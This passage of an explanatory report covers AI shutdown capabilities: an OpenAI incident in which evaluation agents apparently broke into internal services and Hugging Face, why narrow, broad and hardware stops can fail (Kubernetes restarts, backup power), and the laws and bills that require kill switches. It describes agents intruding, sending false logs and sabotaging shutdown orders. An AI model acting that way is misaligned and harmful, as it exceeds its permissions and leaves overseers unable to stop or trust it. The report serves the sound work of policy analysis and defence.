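On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to one of these evaluations. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity brought down an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Responders examined the service on 5 July and found evidence of an intrusion. That day they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was online early on 6 July, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on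 7 July. OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it the next day.

On 27 June, the on-call staff judged that a stop was unnecessary. The report does not suggest that a broken stop mechanism caused this decision, and a successful stop test the day before would not have changed it. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

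OpenAI made a separate decision to resume on 7 July. It had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of what the agents had been doing. After a stop, someone also has to decide what evidence is sufficient for a restart.

Many research workloads shared one credential for the package service, so revoking it to stop one agent would also have cut off the others. As part of its repairs on 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads.

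OpenAI's later plan covers the decision to stop as well as the means of stopping. Programs monitor the models' written reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims for them to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody thought a stop was required.

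Together, the two periods could allow an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, which is longer than Knight Capital's 45 minutes of runaway trading. Staff can act sooner, and OpenAI is also working on a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to a page within a short time. This would work like a lease that expires unless staff respond. It would help when operators fail to act, which seems to be common, judging by HSE's figures.

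When it published the report, OpenAI was still developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the whole company by workload, agent or type of evaluation. These tools will need the kind of search that failed in the invoice example, so their records must be updated whenever a name or location changes. The plan also assigns responsibility for pausing or ending activity, isolating systems and approving their return to service. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

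### Stops that come too late or stop too much

Matt Garman, CEO of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argued on 23 November 2026 that better engineering makes AI safer than a kill switch does. Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* quotes him as saying that "no one relies on the emergency brake as their main source of protection". He thinks an agent should have no more permissions than the person operating it, and often far fewer. TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'* (2026) reports that he compared AI models to water, which doesn't intend to enter a basement but will get in through any crack in the foundation.

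Garman is right to prefer limiting permissions when harm happens quickly. Stopping an agent cannot recall a payment or make stolen data secret again, and people have to notice a problem and decide what to do before they can stop the agent. An invoice agent that cannot pay more than a few hundred dollars without approval will do limited damage in that time. Garman's company sells tools for limiting permissions, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

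The car comparison also supports testing the stop, since inspectors test emergency brakes. An upgrade can also give agents the wrong permissions. If the upgrade that hid the 20 agents had given them broader access, the company would have needed the stop more than before.

A second objection is that an emergency stop interrupts systems that are working properly. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive of the data company ThoughtSpot points out that large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services, and that shutting them all down because one agent misbehaves could do more damage than the agent. The article recommends knowing which credentials and network paths each agent can reach, so that staff can revoke access to a single system.

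Feldgoise and colleagues agree that broader interventions may cause more disruption, but they still see a use for emergency stops. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, and a serious enough incident can justify the disruption. Helen Toner, CSET's executive director, says in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that no single switch will be enough, but emergency overrides at different layers can help with some problems.

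A narrow stop needs accurate records of which agents run where, under what names and with which keys, and even a routine upgrade can make those records wrong. A broad stop needs less information. In the invoice example, an order to stop one group missed all 20 agents, while an order to stop everything in the payments department would have reached them but also stopped many programs that were working properly. A company therefore needs both, and staff should know how long to wait for evidence that the narrow stop has worked before they use the broad one.

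The consequences of a broad stop can also keep people from using it. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that shutting down a data centre halts everything in it, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He said that if those in charge are not liable for failing to use the switch, it may never be rational for them to use it.

### The case for hardware stops

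Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, wants hardware to include ways of stopping the AI systems that run on it. Most current safety work is in software, he said in a speech reported by TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, and "it assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". He wanted to be sure that this was possible, though he did not claim that it wasn't. OpenAI's proposals include real-time kill switches across a cluster of AI chips, and measurements that reveal abnormal behaviour.

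A technician who cuts the power to a machine stops every program on it, including programs nobody had listed. This hardware stop does not depend on the harness, the stop service or the name of a group. Vermeer thinks cutting the power could be "trivially easy" within a single building. A hardware stop also protects against an agent that has gained control of the software on its machine, provided the agent cannot reach the switch.

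Cutting power from outside the building is less reliable. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages of response to an AI system that has escaped control, in this order: monitoring, voluntary disconnection from the network or revoking credentials, shutdown of the model, shutdown of the data centre, forced disconnection from the network, and disconnection from the electricity grid. The paper puts grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and most costly measure. It may also fail to stop anything, since data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power.

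An electricity company can cut only the grid supply to a data centre, while the data centre's operator can also shut down its generators and batteries. The company that owns the agents often controls none of these, because it rents its machines from a cloud provider and may not know which building they are in. If it uses a model hosted by another company, cutting the power to its machines stops the harness but leaves the model serving other customers. This is usually enough to stop the agents, because the model takes no actions without a harness.

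Colgan and colleagues also warn that cutting power is unlikely to work against a system that can move elsewhere faster than people can find it and order a shutdown. An ordinary deployment can have this problem even if the agent doesn't intend to move, because orchestrators restart programs from failed machines on other machines. When a machine stops responding, Kubernetes by default waits about five minutes and then starts replacements for its pods on other machines that have room. Agents that stop when the power is cut may therefore be running again a few minutes later. The operator also has to set the target number of pods to zero, and a test of the power switch has to last longer than the five-minute wait.

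## Laws and bills that require an AI shutdown capability, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the European Union adopted a law that requires a way to stop certain AI systems. California's legislature passed a bill the same year requiring a shutdown capability for the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of the US Congress proposed federal shutdown requirements, and Newsom asked a group of experts to revisit the subject. These measures all call for a shutdown capability, but they differ on whether anyone has to recheck it after the system changes.

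| Text | Who needs a stop, and for what | Who may order a stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The person overseeing the system; regulators can also order a system off the market | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train | The developer | Vetoed in September 2024 |
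| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Large companies selling access to models whose computing cost more than $100 million | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security in an emergency | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies selling advanced AI models in the United States | The company | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate in September 2026 |
| California's 2026 recommendations | Developers of large AI systems | The developer, or state officials in an emergency | Not binding; they need legislation |

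### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that sort job applications, score people's credit, or act as safety components in products such as machinery. An agent that only pays invoices would normally not count as high-risk.

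Under the EU AI Act, a provider must test a high-risk system before selling it and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Providers do this check themselves for most uses on the Act's high-risk list. After the sale, they must keep managing risks, monitor the system's performance and have a procedure for handling modifications. Article 14 covers the whole period of use, so on paper a provider whose stop function fails after an upgrade no longer meets the requirement.

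The weakness is that a firm may not know when it needs a new assessment. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Suppose a recruitment firm moves its screening agents to a new group and its stop service can no longer find them. The move has broken compliance with Article 14, so it is a substantial modification and requires a new assessment. But the firm will learn this only if someone tests the stop and finds that it has failed.

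The Act does not require such a test, though a careful provider might write one into its modification procedure. The Act also leaves a gap for systems that continue to learn after sale, because changes the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. This exemption is sensible for routine learning, but a planned change can break the shutdown function as easily as an unplanned one.

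Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### California's definition of a full shutdown

California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. It required developers to have the "capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and its derivatives (adapted versions), as long as the developer controlled them. Companies that rented out large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down customers' covered models.

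Under the April draft, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the shutdown duty lasted only until a model qualified for an exemption as sufficiently safe. The final bill had no such exemption and required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards and capabilities every year. A later California Assembly committee analysis also lists third-party audits among the bill's requirements.

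SB 1047 required developers to have a shutdown capability from the start and to review it annually. Because the reviews were scheduled by date rather than prompted by changes to the system, a developer could make dozens of changes between reviews without testing the shutdown capability.

According to the California Assembly, the bill's sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth group Encode Justice, while trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Critics objected to the shutdown requirement, new liability for harm, and identity checks on cloud customers, according to the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) analysis of SB 53, which California passed the following year. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports and omits the shutdown requirement.

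### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would cover companies that operate a system developed using more than $100 million of computing, offer outside users access to it, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from processing new requests, cut off users, block suspicious accounts, reduce the model's computing power, disable individual capabilities, or shut it down completely.

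The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident", such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry it out, since the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would then have to confirm that it had complied, and officials could verify this through audits, operational data and on-site inspections.

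Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to "maintain the technical capability" to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Because the duty is continuing, a company whose upgrade disabled that capability would presumably be in breach from that day. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the ordinary fine at up to $2 million a day. At that rate, a failure that stayed hidden for eleven months could cost about $670 million.

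The threat of such a fine gives a company a strong reason to test. A dormant failure could still go unnoticed, however, and a company might hesitate to run a test that could document its own breach. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page with text from the advocacy group ControlAI, describes mandatory testing before deployment. Anadolu describes inspections after an emergency order. Neither account mentions a test required when a component is replaced between deployment and such an order. If the shutdown mechanism broke in that interval, officials might not find out until a company tried to obey the order and couldn't.

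One provision might require companies to move services that depend on a stopped model to a backup or an earlier version. As with Knight Capital's rollback, the older version may lack a working stop, so companies would need to test the stop on the backup too.

### The Emergency Button Act and other federal proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to equip it with a kill switch, and the companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead,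 and Kennedy refused because another study could delay the bill further. Anews mentions no testing requirement, so the bill as reported would require only that a switch exist.

Other proposals focus on the power to order a stop. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would also license independent organisations to assess developers. On 19 November three House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act with emergency authority against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that an updated Frontier Act would penalise near misses. If the final definition of a near miss included a failed shutdown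 test, companies would have to treat a broken shutdown mechanism as an incident before it caused harm.

Any of these bills not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sees signs that kill-switch rules might attract large majorities in both parties. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

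### California returns to the subject

In his order of 18 September 2026, Newsom asked a four-person expert group how companies and the state could ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous model, including how independent parties might check the emergency shutoff. The order does not itself require companies to build a shutoff. The state published the resulting recommendations in November.

Under the panel's recommendations, as described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations also call for independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*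 reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. The panel also suggested that the state might assign auditors to the companies' work, instead of the companies doing so themselves.

Of these texts, the recommendations come closest to a duty to re-verify, because a demonstration is better evidence than a written promise and ongoing outside testing could catch a stop that fails after release. Much still depends on how legislators draft the standards, since an evaluator could test a model continuously for dangerous abilities without ever ordering it to stop. The recommendations also define their stages by the life of the model, but a company may replace a harness or an orchestrator several times without changing the model.

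California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control to order a shutdown. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its guidance.

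California has already enacted some of the laws needed to check AI systems. SB 813 provides for independent organisations that can verify them, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The shutdown power still needs a separate law, which legislators could propose from 7 December. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through.

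### The case for a legal duty and the objections

Lieu argues that AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions, so people need a dependable way to interrupt it and the government needs clear authority to order an interruption. A fine for failing to stop its machines would also counter a company's commercial reasons for leaving them on.

A duty on developers to shut down their models may not cover copies that other companies run. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer has no operational control over the agent. SB 1047 would have required the developer to shut down only the derivatives it controlled, and the AI Kill Switch Act would cover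 the firm only if it earned $500 million a year from the system. Neither bill clearly makes anyone responsible for stopping this agent. Colgan and colleagues fault current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were "far more likely" to misuse the federal power or create unforeseen problems than to stop an intrusion with it. Kennedy's bill avoids government misuse by leaving the switch with the companies, but a company might not use it if stopping is too expensive. California's approach, in which orders take effect immediately and courts can review them, seems better, provided that judges can act quickly enough to limit a mistaken order.

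Thierer also warned of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the minimum the government requires. This objection is serious when a company can satisfy its duty with one successful test, but weaker when it must repeat the test whenever the system changes.

Stopping a widely used model would also disrupt businesses that depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about the House bill. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The revenue and cost thresholds in the House bill would exclude most such software, but a clinic could still lose a service that relies on a covered model. Being able to disable a single capability reduces this risk, but each partial stop adds a function that an upgrade can break.

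### What triggers a new test

Whether a law requires a shutdown capability to be maintained, and not just built, depends on when it requires a new test. The EU requires one after a change that has already affected compliance, and SB 1047 called for one every year. Public accounts of the AI Kill Switch Act mention tests before deployment and inspections after an order. California's recommendations call for testing at every stage of a model's life, but their published summaries do not specifically mention a shutdown test when a component is replaced.

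Suppose a covered company keeps its model but replaces the harness, and the new harness does not respond to the old stop message. A duty to maintain the shutdown capability would make this a breach, and an audit might eventually find it. But none of these provisions, as written or publicly described, clearly requires the company to order a stop on the day of the replacement and check that the agents have halted. The FDA came closer to such a requirement in 1986, when it demanded that AECL retest the Therac-25 after every software change.

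Legislators could close the gap with a narrower rule than the FDA's. The rule would require a company to list the components its shutdown mechanism depends on, including those that suppliers run, and to repeat an end-to-end shutdown test after replacing any of them. Companies would not have to repeat the test after every trivial edit. The list would also be the weakest part of the rule, because a company cannot list a dependency it does not know about.
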